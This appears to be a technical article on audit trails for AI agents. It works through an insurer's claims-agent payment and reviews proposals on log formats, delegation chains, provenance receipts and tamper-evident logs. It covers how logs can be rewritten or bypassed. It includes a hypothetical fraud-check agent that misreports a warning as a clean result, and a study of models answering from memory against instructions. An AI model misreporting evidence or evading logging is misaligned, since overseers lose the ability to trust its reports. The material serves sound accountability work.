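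Aegis also doesn't cover calls made outside the modified client library. If the insurer's staff wrote a script that paid claims directly, Aegis wouldn't record those payments, even though it recorded every call by the claims agent.

### The fields in *Agent Audit Trail*

A common format would let auditors read traces from different vendors. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes one with twelve mandatory fields. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Version 01 dates from August 2026. For event 8, the entry written after the payment could look like this, with shortened identifiers:

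| Mandatory field | Content | Value for event 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `record_id` | Unique identifier of the entry | r-108 |
| `timestamp` | Time of the event | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07.410 UTC |
| `agent_id` | Lasting identifier of the agent | claims-agent |
| `agent_version` | Version of the agent's software | 3.4.0 |
| `session_id` | Identifier of the run | s-41 |
| `action_type` | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event | Tool call |
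| `action_detail` | Fields that depend on the type | Name of the payment tool, fingerprint of the arguments |
| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | Success |
| `trust_level` | Degree of identity verification, from L0 (none) to L4 | L2 |
| `parent_record_id` | Identifier of the previous entry | r-107 |
| `prev_hash` | Fingerprint of the previous entry | A string of 64 characters |
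| `record_phase` | Time of writing: before, during or after the action | After |

This entry would satisfy the format, but an auditor couldn't use it to judge the payment. No mandatory field names the person the agent acted for. An optional field can identify a person who intervened, preferably by role or pseudonym. The language model's identifier is also optional, so the insurer could change models and the mandatory fields would stay the same.

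The sum is also missing. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the entry and uses fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the data. An auditor who already has the payment order can confirm that it matches the fingerprint, but can't read 2,400 euros from the fingerprint alone. The raw data must be kept in a separate system, linked by `record_id`. If that system deletes it, it may become impossible to check whether the payment followed the insurer's rule on payments above 1,000 euros. In Sharif's worked example, a payment of 500 pounds, the readable sum appears only in an optional cost field on the entry before the transfer.

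The `record_phase` field is new in version 01. Sharif added it because a log written after an action can't show that anyone checked the action first. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the draft requires an entry before every payment and another with the result. The insurer's agent is probably not high-risk, but its approval rule is a good reason to write both entries. "Success" in the first entry then means only that the payment may proceed. The phase is only a label, so it can be wrong. In the worked example, an entry marked as written before a sanctions check already contains the check's duration, 145 milliseconds.

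This draft and the one on auditing architecture discussed below are proposals, not adopted standards. Internet-Drafts lapse after at most six months unless their authors renew them and, according to their standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF's page for the first version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual document with no IETF group responsible for it. Version 01 expires on 19 February 2027. Its legal sections need correction because they give August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty and describe ISO/IEC 24970, the draft standard on logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

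### Who records what in the auditing architecture

In May 2026, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, proposed a division of roles in place of a single list of fields. This draft is due to expire on 19 November 2026. It has three acting roles, and each produces records of its own part:

- The user is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The user's side records requests, approvals and refusals.
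- The agent records its decisions, actions and delegations. An agent that another agent calls is a sub-agent, with narrower permissions.
- The tool or outside service records the request as it arrived, independently of the agent's account.

A separate auditing service converts the records to a common format, signs them and stores them. It can also collect evidence about the software that produced a record and register the record in an outside log. An auditor then compares the agent's actions with the user's request and the permissions in force at the time.

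Kuehlewind and Birkholz keep the auditing service separate because an agent that records itself can produce useful data but can't, on its own, give an outsider proof that the agent can't later deny. One organisation may still fill several roles. If the insurer runs both the agent and the recorder, the draft calls for an independent recorder or registration in an outside log. They concede that their design can't help if a service refuses to record an event or if the operators of all the roles collude.

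The draft has four types of record. Interaction records cover conversations and approvals, action records cover tool calls, delegation records cover transfers of authority, and authorisation transition records cover changes in permission. A shared identifier links all the records of a task, and each record refers to an earlier event. At the insurer, an auditor could start from the claims handler's request in event 1 and follow the references to event 8. The auditor could then check the harness's record of event 8 against the payment system's own record.

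The sample action record includes the agent, the user on whose behalf it acts, and the chain between them, but not the action's arguments or outcome. The samples are only illustrations, and the authors leave the exact fields to later specifications. Sharif's format includes an outcome but no user.

### The record for the approved payment

To make event 8 auditable, the insurer can combine the two drafts and add some fields of its own. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, gives a useful test for what to add. Each entry should show who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with which tool, under whose authority and under which rules. Added to the twelve mandatory fields, the following would meet that test for the payment:

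| Added field | Value for event 8 | What the auditor loses without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requester | Claims handler 311, in event 1 | The person at the start of the chain |
| Delegation chain | Claims handler → claims agent → payment tool | The line of responsibility for the payment |
| Planner and executor | The claims agent, in both roles | Any difference between the agent that chose the payment and the agent that made it |
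| Arguments | 2,400 euros, claim 5520, the claimant's bank account | The facts needed to apply the rule |
| Rule | Payment rule, version 7 | The limit in force that day |
| Approval | Reference to the entry for event 7 | The link between this payment and the manager's decision |
| Earlier attempt | Reference to the entry for event 6 | The fact that the harness had blocked the payment once |
| Credential | The claims agent's own payment credential | Confirmation from the payment system that this agent paid |
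| Transaction number | The payment system's number | The match with the bank's ledger |
| Recorder | The checkpoint | The means to tell this entry from a self-report |

The extra fields need little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes, so an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day would fill roughly 3 to 7 gigabytes a year. But the fields contain personal data, so the insurer would have to restrict access to them or keep them in the separate system that Sharif describes.

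The approval reference also helps to establish the order of events. The insurer's rule requires approval before payment, but the approval system and the harness may run on machines with different clocks. If the approval system's clock is two seconds fast, the manager's approval can appear to come after the payment it permitted. Sharif requires synchronised clocks and an alert when they drift by more than 100 milliseconds. If the harness also writes an entry before the payment, and that entry refers to the approval, the auditor can determine the order without comparing clocks.

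### Where the delegation chain breaks

A complete entry for event 8 depends on information from several systems, and if any of them fails to pass it on, the entry will be incomplete. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) divide authority into five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. At the insurer, these are the claims handler, the insurer itself, the claims agent, the fraud-check agent, and the payment system or outside service. The insurer has its own layer because the handler's request isn't enough to authorise an action that the insurer's rules forbid.

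Now suppose the insurer gives the claims agent, the fraud-check agent and a nightly correction script the same service account, "claims-service". For event 8, the payment system records that "claims-service" paid 2,400 euros. The entry is accurate, but it could refer to any of the three programs. The checkpoint's entry still identifies the claims agent, but the payment record no longer confirms it. If the script made a payment without passing the checkpoint, the account name would be the only evidence of which program made it.

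A valid log-in also doesn't show whether the right person authorised this particular action for this particular task. Surapani and colleagues point out that, with an agent, the entity that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Separate credentials for each agent, which Kuehlewind and Birkholz also propose, would at least let the payment system identify which agent made the request. The request must also include the chain of authorisation back to the claims handler.

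The hand-off in event 4 can break the chain even when every agent has its own account. Suppose the fraud-check agent keeps its own trace and checks thirty claims in the same minute. Its trace contains thirty calls to the outside service, one of which returned a warning. If the entries hold only fingerprints of the arguments and no reference to the claims agent's run, the auditor can follow the chain from event 5 only as far as the fraud-check agent, and can't easily tell which claim drew the warning or whether it was the claim paid in event 8.

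Sharif's draft doesn't fully prevent this. It requires a reference to the new run when an agent splits into parallel paths, but for an ordinary delegation it requires only the receiving agent, its trust level and a fingerprint of the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a more useful sample entry for hand-offs, which lists the calling agent, the called agent, the overall task, the parent task, the permissions and the outcome. The insurer should keep that entry as well as the fraud-check agent's own trace. If the claims agent's trace contains only a summary such as "fraud check passed", the auditor can't see who obtained the result or on whose authority, a loss that *SARC* warns about.

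A complete delegation chain doesn't show that each agent had suitable permissions. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, and its Token Exchange extension can list the successive actors inside an access token. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain does not by itself narrow the authority passed along it. The fraud-check agent could present a token with a complete chain back to the claims handler and still have permission to make payments, which a fraud check doesn't need. A delegation entry should therefore state what the receiving agent may do and until when, as the sample by Kuehlewind and Birkholz does.

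*Mandato* (2026) goes further with a signed mandate that specifies the permitted tools, the limits on their use, the duration and the person for whom the agent acts. A checkpoint compares every call with the mandate and records whether it allowed or refused the call. *Mandato* presents a plan for evaluating the system but no results yet.

The chain of authority is harder to check outside the insurer. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, no production-ready standard lets every service involved in a task trace the authority back to the original person when the task passes through several agents. The insurer can keep the full chain for event 5 in its own trace, but it can't assume that the outside service has verified it.

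### Retries, refusals and approvals

A trace that keeps only the final successful call would reduce events 6, 7 and 8 to one payment. The refusal, the approval and any retry need their own entries because each provides information that the payment entry can't.

Suppose the payment system doesn't reply in event 8 and the harness sends the request again. If the harness overwrites the first attempt with the result of the second, the trace shows one payment, although the payment system may have made two. If it records each attempt separately with a shared payment reference, the auditor knows to look for two transfers in the ledger. Sharif's format can mark the first attempt as a timeout, but it has no type for retries, so the second would look like an unrelated call unless the insurer added the reference.

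The entry for a refusal needs the full arguments of the call that the harness stopped, the rule and the reason. Without the arguments, the auditor can't tell whether the payment in event 8 was the one the harness had blocked in event 6 or whether the agent had changed the payee. Sharif requires the entry for a refused decision to exist before the action could run, and lists nine optional reason codes, from a revoked agent to a sanctioned payee. None is specifically for a missing approval, though an organisation may define its own.

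An auditor searching for approvals in a trace that uses Sharif's format could mistake the agent's own decision for a manager's consent. A "decision" entry describes a decision by the agent, and "approve" is one of the suggested values. In the worked example, the entry before the 500-pound transfer reads "approve", with a confidence of 0.97, and no human takes part. The entry for event 7 therefore has to record that a person made the decision and identify that person. If the manager never answers, the trace must record that too, because an expired request is neither an approval nor a refusal.

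Kuehlewind and Birkholz's authorisation transition record suits event 7 better. It gives the permissions before and after the change, the trigger and the person responsible. Before the approval, the claims agent could pay up to 1,000 euros on its own. Afterwards, it could make one payment of 2,400 euros to this claimant, for claim 5520. The entry has to state the restriction to one payment on one claim. If it said only that the agent could now pay 2,400 euros, the agent could pay that sum twice, and both payment entries would refer to a genuine approval.

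## Recording the evidence behind a claim or an action

Even with all these entries, the trace wouldn't show the evidence behind the decision to pay 2,400 euros. It would show that the agents read the claim file, queried the policy database and ran a fraud check before the payment. But the claims agent could have taken the result of that check as a reason to pay or a reason not to, or ignored it. A list of tool calls gives the order of events, and an earlier event isn't necessarily a reason for a later one.

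To fill this gap, the trace needs provenance, meaning recorded links from a statement or an action to the source or tool result it rests on. (Research papers usually call such a statement a "claim". At an insurer that word is taken, so "statement" is safer.)

Suppose the outside service answered the call in event 5 with two sentences: "No entry in the fraud register. The bank account appears in two earlier cases." The fraud-check agent then reported to the claims agent, "The bank account appears in no earlier cases", and named the service's reply as its source. The claims agent went on to attempt the payment. An auditor can ask four separate questions about that reply:

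| Question | Where the answer comes from | Answer for the fraud check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the source available? | The harness's record | Yes, to the fraud-check agent; the claims agent received only the report |
| Did the agent cite it? | The agent's own text | Yes |
| Does it support the statement? | A comparison of the two texts | No, it contradicts the statement |
| Did it cause the decision to pay? | Reruns with the source changed or removed | Unknown |

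### Availability, citation, support and cause

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of 71 works, explains why these questions need different kinds of evidence. The harness can log which sources an agent received. A citation is a self-report, because the model writes it, and the survey ranks it as the weakest kind of link. Whether a source supports a claim depends on what both texts mean, so a person, a program or another model has to judge it. Whether a source caused a claim or an action depends on what would have happened without that source, which a log doesn't record.

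Each of these can be present without the others. An agent can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. A tool result can change a decision without justifying it. The survey cites SourceCheckup, a reference-checking method, which found that a source can be relevant without supporting the particular statement it is cited for. A training reward for provenance, such as the one in the TRACER method, therefore has to depend on more than whether a citation is present.

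Wang and colleagues also treat omission as a separate relation, and at the insurer it may be the most dangerous one. If the fraud-check agent had reported only "No entry in the fraud register", its statement would have been true, properly cited and fully supported, but it would have left out the warning about the bank account. An auditor can discover the omission only if the harness kept the service's whole reply, including the uncited warning.

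Wang and colleagues advise a company with money to spend on auditability to keep logging at the level of steps, rather than logging every fragment of text the model reads and writes. They recommend spending the money on software that can rerun a decision under changed conditions and on trained people who judge whether sources support statements. More detailed logs produce neither kind of evidence. Even if a log contained every word the fraud-check agent read, someone would still have to notice that "two" had become "no". The advice follows from their definitions rather than from an experiment, but it is hard to fault.

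### A receipt for a single statement

Before anyone can judge whether a source supports a statement, they need to know they have the right source and the right statement. For example, when the fraud-check agent handles many insurance claims at once, someone could attach another claimant's clean reply to claim 5520, and the reply and the trace would each look valid on their own.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, an October paper, propose a record that ties these pieces together. The software that runs the agent builds a receipt for each statement. For the fraud-check agent's report, it would do so as follows:

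1. It stores the exact wording of the statement and its location: the number of the event, the field within that event, and the positions of the first and last characters. It also computes a fingerprint of the wording.
2. It stores the passage that the agent cited, with an identifier for the document, the character positions, the exact quotation and another fingerprint. The quotation lets a person read the passage, and the fingerprint lets a program check it.
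3. It records which version of the source the agent saw and whether the agent had permission to read it. The fraud service may give a different answer tomorrow, so the insurer would have to keep a copy of the reply.
4. It writes out all events up to and including the agent's answer in a standard form and computes one fingerprint for the whole sequence. Adding, removing or reordering an event would change that fingerprint.
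5. It combines the results of the earlier steps into a joint fingerprint.

The last step uses SHA-256, a standard function for computing fingerprints:

$$D_{\text{joint}} = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\text{label} \parallel D_{\text{exec}} \parallel h_c \parallel J(\rho_c) \parallel H_R \parallel H_m\big)$$

The sign $\parallel$ means the pieces are joined end to end. The label marks the data as a receipt, and $D_{\text{exec}}$ is the fingerprint of the run so far. $h_c$ is the fingerprint of the statement, and $J(\rho_c)$ is the statement's location. $H_R$ is a fingerprint of the source references, and $H_m$ is a fingerprint of the description of the run and its source versions. If someone moves the receipt to another statement, run or version of a source, at least one of these pieces changes and the joint fingerprint no longer matches.

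An auditor's program can later extract the same characters from the stored event, reread the source passage and recompute every fingerprint without running the agent. In tests by Hu and colleagues, writing, checking and rechecking the receipts took a total of about 2 milliseconds per run.

A test of the design made 1,280 substitutions of ten kinds in valid receipts, such as swapping statements, sources or whole runs. The checks detected 1,275 of them (99.6%). A simpler record, with a citation, a trace and a shared run number, detected 94.5% of swaps between runs but only 22.7% of cases in which a receipt had been moved to a different statement. The run number shows which run a source belongs to, but not which of the agent's statements the source is meant to support.

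Hu and colleagues then removed one check at a time. Each removal cut detection of the attacks that the check targeted to between 1.6% and 6.3% and left detection of other attacks unchanged. One check therefore doesn't make up for the loss of another, and an insurer that left out source versions would miss nearly all substitutions of an outdated source. The attacks were designed to break the links that the receipt protects, so the 99.6% figure shows that the checks work but doesn't measure how much real tampering they would catch.

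The design also depends on the software that runs the agent to log what the agent sees accurately and without tampering, because that software computes the fingerprint of the run only after the agent has answered. If the insurer's harness had wrongly logged the service's reply as "no earlier cases", the receipt would have preserved the error and passed every check.

### Whether the source supports the statement

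A valid receipt can accompany a wrong answer. In one test, Hu and colleagues took 128 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions with source documents, and used the title of the top-ranked document as each question's answer. Every receipt was valid because the title appeared in the source, but the title matched the correct answer for only 7.8% of the questions.

They therefore check the receipt separately from whether the passage supports the statement. Their simplest test of support, word overlap, accepts a statement if the passage contains it verbatim, ignoring capitals and spacing, or contains at least half of its distinct words. When they altered 16 valid receipts so that each statement was misleading but still shared enough words with its source, all 16 passed. When they damaged the same 16 receipts in nine other ways, such as altering quotations or reordering events, the receipts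 failed in all 144 trials. The fraud-check agent's report would pass the word-overlap test, since seven of its eight words appear in the sentence it contradicts.

A larger test used 384 pairs of statements and passages. Two people labelled each pair without seeing the programs' verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. The methods did very differently on the same pairs:

| Method | Unsupported statements accepted | Supported statements accepted |
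| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid receipt, with no check of meaning | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 88.5% |
| Model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 14.6% | 87.0% |
| Language model as judge | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Word overlap plus consistency checks | 7.3% | 85.4% |

The method in the last row requires every number, name and date in the statement to occur in the passage. It also rejects a pair if the statement contains a word from a list of opposites, such as "opened", and the passage contains that word's opposite. It needs no language model and takes 0.23 milliseconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for the judge, but it rejects slightly more statements that the source supports.

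Even so, it would probably accept the fraud-check agent's report, because the report contains no number, name or date that is missing from the service's reply. The list of opposites wouldn't help either, since 15 of its 23 pairs are colours and none covers the word "no". The method can be useful outside familiar cases, as it still accepted only 9.4% of unsupported statements on kinds of error that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its development. But an insurer would want its own list of the ways a fraud warning can turn into a clean report.

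Other methods in the survey differ mainly in how much text they check at once. ALCE tests whether the sources cited in a generated answer support the text they accompany. FActScore splits a long answer into single facts and checks each separately, which matters when one sentence mixes a true statement with a false one. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods mostly compare final answers with retrieved documents. They rarely cover tool results, stored memories or messages between agents, such as the one the insurer's fraud report depends on.

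### Answers that the trace can't account for

Sometimes there is no source to check, because the agent gives an answer without having looked anything up. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a July paper on checking traces against formal rules, measured how often this happens. Their grounding formula requires everything the answer names to have appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls:

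$$\forall e \in \mathrm{ent}(a):\; e \in \mathrm{out}(\tau)$$

Here $a$ is the final answer and $\tau$ is the trace. The function $\mathrm{ent}$ picks out the file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer, and $\mathrm{out}$ collects those that the tools returned. The formula holds only if every identifier in the answer also appears in the tool output. In one run, the agent's long answer named 76 identifiers, and 53 of them had appeared in files it had read, so the whole answer counted as ungrounded.

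Elkoussy and Perez wrote 160 questions about 16 public collections of Python code, each asking where a particular function or class was defined. Three models had tools for listing directories and reading files. Each model answered every question twice under each of two prompts, which gave 1,917 usable traces. The default prompt included instructions to read the source code and not to "rely on memory".

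The two larger models often did not follow that instruction. Under the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave a correct but ungrounded answer in 49.7% of runs, and Gemma-4-31B did so in 48.8%. Neither gave any answer that was both correct and grounded. A test that scored only the final answers would have marked about half of them correct, without showing that the trace contained no adequate basis for those answers.

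In judging whether an answer was "ungrounded", the program counted only files that the agent had opened, not paths it had seen in a directory listing. Many agents answered from the listings alone. A listing is some evidence that a file exists, but it doesn't show which functions the file contains. One agent looked through three directories of the plotting library matplotlib, opened no file, and named a plausible location for a function that was defined elsewhere.

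Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models were recalling code from their training, but the experiment does not establish this either. If they were, one would expect them to do best on popular code. The main text reports that accuracy fell as the code became less popular, but the appendix table shows the opposite, with accuracy of 52.0% for the least popular group and 24.0% for the most popular. The popular collections may also be larger and harder to search, so even a consistent result would be hard to interpret. The trace can show that an answer had no recorded basis without showing where the answer came from.

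The formula can also pass a wrong answer. If an agent opens a file and then wrongly names it as the location of the function, the answer counts as grounded because the path appeared in a tool result. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave grounded but incorrect answers in 48.4% of default-prompt runs. A refusal also passes, because it contains nothing to check. In the fraud check, the formula would accept the false statement "The bank account appears in no earlier cases", provided that every account number in it matched the service's reply.

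To see whether the formula measures support, Elkoussy and Perez asked another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge each trace. The judge and the formula agreed on 77.6% of traces, which sounds respectable. But the formula called only 20.9% of traces grounded and the judge only 6.4%. Two unrelated methods with those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time by chance, mostly by both answering "ungrounded". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

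$$\frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09$$

A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.09 is very weak.

Elkoussy and Perez's figures don't fit their conclusion that the judge treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient for support. The figures imply that only about 2.4% of traces passed both the judge and the formula, so more than half of the traces that the judge accepted had failed the formula. The judge may have accepted them because it also had the directory listings. The result for the two larger models is still more secure than the kappa suggests. Under the default prompt, the judge and the formula agreed on more than 97% of those models' traces, nearly always that the answer lacked support. Most of the disagreement came from the smallest model.

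### Whether the evidence caused the decision

None of these checks can show that the fraud report led the claims agent to attempt the payment. The agent might attempt every payment that the policy covers, whatever the fraud check returns. Its chain of thought might mention the fraud report, but the chain of thought is also a self-report.

The most direct test is to rerun the decision with the evidence changed. The insurer could restore the claims agent to its state just before event 6, replace the false report with the service's actual reply, and connect the agent to a dummy payment system. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the insurer would need to run each version several times. If the agent attempted the payment in 19 of 20 runs with the false report and in 2 of 20 with the actual reply, the report would have made a large difference. If it attempted the payment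 in 19 of 20 runs with either one, the fault would lie mainly in how the claims agent treats fraud reports. AgenTracer, one of the systems in the survey, uses reruns and planted faults in a similar way to find the agent and the step responsible for a failure.

Such a test is possible only if the harness saved the agent's full input and the model's identifier, and the insurer can still run that model. Reruns can also miss a cause. If the claims agent had two clean reports and either would have been enough, removing one would not change the decision, although the agent may have relied on both. Wang and colleagues note that annotators of the same run can defensibly disagree about whether the decision depended on evidence that was present but unnecessary.

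Another approach is for the software to label each piece of information with its origin or trustworthiness and carry the label along as the agent uses it. For event 8, the labels could show whether the payee's account number came from the insurer's records or from a document the claimant attached. A plain log would show that the agent opened the attachment and later made a payment, but not that the attachment supplied the account number.

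The survey describes several such systems. Fides labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness while the agent runs, and can block forbidden data flows. Agent-Sentry traces the values in sensitive tool arguments back to their sources. NeuroTaint analyzes the run afterwards and tries to trace influence that persists after information is summarized or stored in the agent's memory. This is hard because a label on a sentence is easily lost when a model paraphrases it. The survey lists all three as not yet peer-reviewed. They also track what influenced an action rather than whether the action was justified, so an account number from a trusted source can still be the wrong one.

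Memory makes both questions harder because the source may lie in an earlier run. Suppose the claims agent had stored the note "this claimant is reliable" months earlier, after reading an email from the claimant. The note could lead the agent to discount a fraud warning, although it provides no evidence for doing so. An auditor could discover this only if the harness had recorded the note's source when the agent wrote it, and every later change and use. Wang and colleagues found that the memory systems they reviewed generally recorded or exposed what the agent stored and retrieved, but none fully supported handling conflicts between memories or checking them against evidence.

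The insurer needs more or less of this evidence depending on what the auditor has to decide. If a rule forbids payment while a fraud warning is open, the time and content of the service's reply are enough to show that event 8 broke the rule, and the auditor doesn't have to establish why the agent paid. The cause matters when the insurer wants to assign responsibility. The trace can show that the fraud-check agent wrote a false report, but not whether the money would have been paid without it.

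The manager who approved the payment in event 7 also shares responsibility for it, but an auditor can't rerun the manager's decision with different evidence. The insurer can at least store the exact screen the manager saw, so that an auditor can check whether the two earlier cases were on it.

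## Protecting the record and coping with missing parts

A stored copy of the manager's screen, like every other entry in the trace, helps an auditor only if nobody has changed it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

An append-only log is the simplest protection. The storage system lets new entries be added but doesn't let old ones be changed or deleted. Linux, for instance, can mark a file as append-only. But an administrator who can switch the protection on can usually switch it off, edit the file and switch it back on. A hash chain can reveal such an edit but not prevent it.

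### A chain of three entries

The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry covers both its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(e_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

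Suppose the manager had approved only 1,400 euros in event 7, but the agent paid 2,400. A short log of the last three events could look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the real 64-character ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harness blocks payment of 2,400 euros | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves 1,400 euros | 7c1e | a94b |
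| 3 | Payment of 2,400 euros | a94b | 3f08 |

An employee who wants to hide the mistake changes the sum in entry 2 to 2,400 euros. To get away with it, the employee has to make three more changes:

1. The new content of entry 2 gives the fingerprint d260, but the entry still says a94b. The employee replaces a94b with d260.
2. Entry 3 still gives a94b as the previous fingerprint. The employee corrects that too.
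3. The correction changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 3f08 to 51e7. The employee writes in the new value.

There is no fourth entry to conflict with the third, so every check now passes. The employee didn't need a password, because SHA-256 is public. In a longer log, a program could recompute all the later entries just as easily.

Digital signatures make this harder. The harness uses a private key to compute a signature from each fingerprint, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, the employee can't sign d260. The chain is still needed, because if the harness signed each entry separately without chaining them, the employee could delete entry 2 and the signatures on the other two would remain valid.

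Signatures protect the log only from people who don't have the key, and the insurer has it. The insurer can replace the history by writing new entries, chaining them and signing them, and so can an intruder who takes over the machine that holds the key.

### What an outside witness adds

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about Brian Kuan's open-source logging package, describes how an operator can delete a day's entries and recompute the chain, and the file will still be consistent. The remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint.

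Suppose a witness had stored "3 entries, latest fingerprint 3f08" before the employee changed the log. The rebuilt chain ends in 51e7, so the auditor sees that someone has altered the log. If the employee had deleted entry 2 instead, the count would be wrong as well. The check still works after the log grows to 500 entries, because the auditor can compare the third entry's fingerprint with the stored one.

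The witness has to be independent because, as Zorz notes, a witness that the operator runs proves nothing to the operator's customers. Kuan has an interest in making this argument, since he plans to fund his project by selling a witness service, but the argument is sound. Even with an independent witness, the operator can rewrite any entries added after the witness's last visit.

A witness can't reveal an event that was never logged. If a script pays a claim without passing the checkpoint, a log that had three entries before the payment still has three afterward, and the witness correctly stores that count. The auditor can discover the payment only from another source, such as the bank's ledger. A witness also can't correct an entry that was false when the harness wrote it.

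### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines a hash chain with an outside witness. The recorder writes an event for each action, with fields that run from the model's proposed action through approval to its effects. The events leave out the chain of thought, partly because it raises privacy concerns and model providers may forbid logging it. The recorder also writes every event in a fixed byte format, because otherwise two programs could write the same fields in a different order and get different fingerprints.

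In the main configuration, the recorder closes a batch every 100 events and uses a Merkle tree to reduce it to one fingerprint. It joins neighbouring fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one, the root, remains. The insurer can then prove that an event belongs to the batch by showing the auditor only that event's record and seven other fingerprints, without revealing the other 99 events.

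The recorder then links the batches:

$$R_t = \mathrm{SHA256}(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

$M_t$ is the root of batch $t$, and $R_t$ is the value that the recorder publishes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep copies of. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the record. The blockchain serves as the witness and receives only fingerprints, not the content of events.

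To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions in each of four ways:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and blockchain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
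| Present a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The last row is closest to the case of the employee who rebuilds the chain, and only the version with an outside witness detected it. Each percentage is based on ten trials.

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, because no later entry referred to it. Closing the batches fixed this in the test, but the 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches of 100, so the final entry was in a closed batch. In a live log, up to 99 of the newest events would still be in an open batch.

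The recorder adds little overhead. It took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. A replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

The price of the witness depends heavily on the blockchain. For 100,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing effort on a test network but assumed the prices. If the insurer's agent produced 10,000 entries a day, it would close a batch about every 14 minutes and pay roughly $84 a year on the cheaper network. An intruder could rewrite up to 14 minutes of entries unnoticed. Smaller batches would shorten that window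 but cost proportionately more.

Most companies probably don't need a blockchain to protect their records. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a hash chain on unalterable storage is enough for an internal audit. If both sides have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping authority or a public transparency log may be simpler and cheaper. A blockchain helps when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. The paper compares these options in theory but doesn't test the alternatives to a blockchain.

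The recorder's structured fields also make events easier to find. In one artificial incident, a text search of the plain log for checks by safety rules returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that one. A log without a hash chain could also have such fields.

The developers say outright that completeness is not a goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an event before the recorder writes it, nothing in the log shows this. The system's name overstates what it does in this respect. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an aircraft's flight recorder is trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. A log written by the operator's own software is more like the crew's logbook. The paper proposes pairing the log with secure hardware that identifies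 the software that wrote it, with the hardware vendor vouching for the identification. This would help show that nobody had replaced the recorder with a doctored version, but an action could still bypass the recorder.

### A trail for the model's history

Agent Flight Recorder stores a fingerprint of the agent's software with each event, so an auditor can see which version made the payment but not who allowed the insurer to use it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) addresses that question with a log of the model's life cycle. The log records the base model a company chose, the data it used for further training, the model's test results, who approved its release and the settings in force afterwards.

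In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was running that day, what instructions it had, and whether anyone had approved a late change. In many companies, that information is spread across test results, configuration files and emails. The proposed audit trail puts it in one sequence and records human decisions as separate events. For each approval or waiver, it records who made the decision, the reason and the conditions.

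The two systems would complement each other at the insurer. The life-cycle trail could show that a committee had approved version 3.4.0 of the claims agent for payments up to a certain sum, and the flight recorder could show that this version made the payment in event 8.

The evidence for the life-cycle trail is thinner. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that chains its entries. They describe its overhead as modest but report no overhead measurements or tampering tests. They also write that an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has cut it short. This is wrong for a bare chain, as the missed final entry in the other test shows, because removing the last ten entries leaves a shorter but valid chain. The library would need a witness to detect the removal.

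### Fingerprints and personal data

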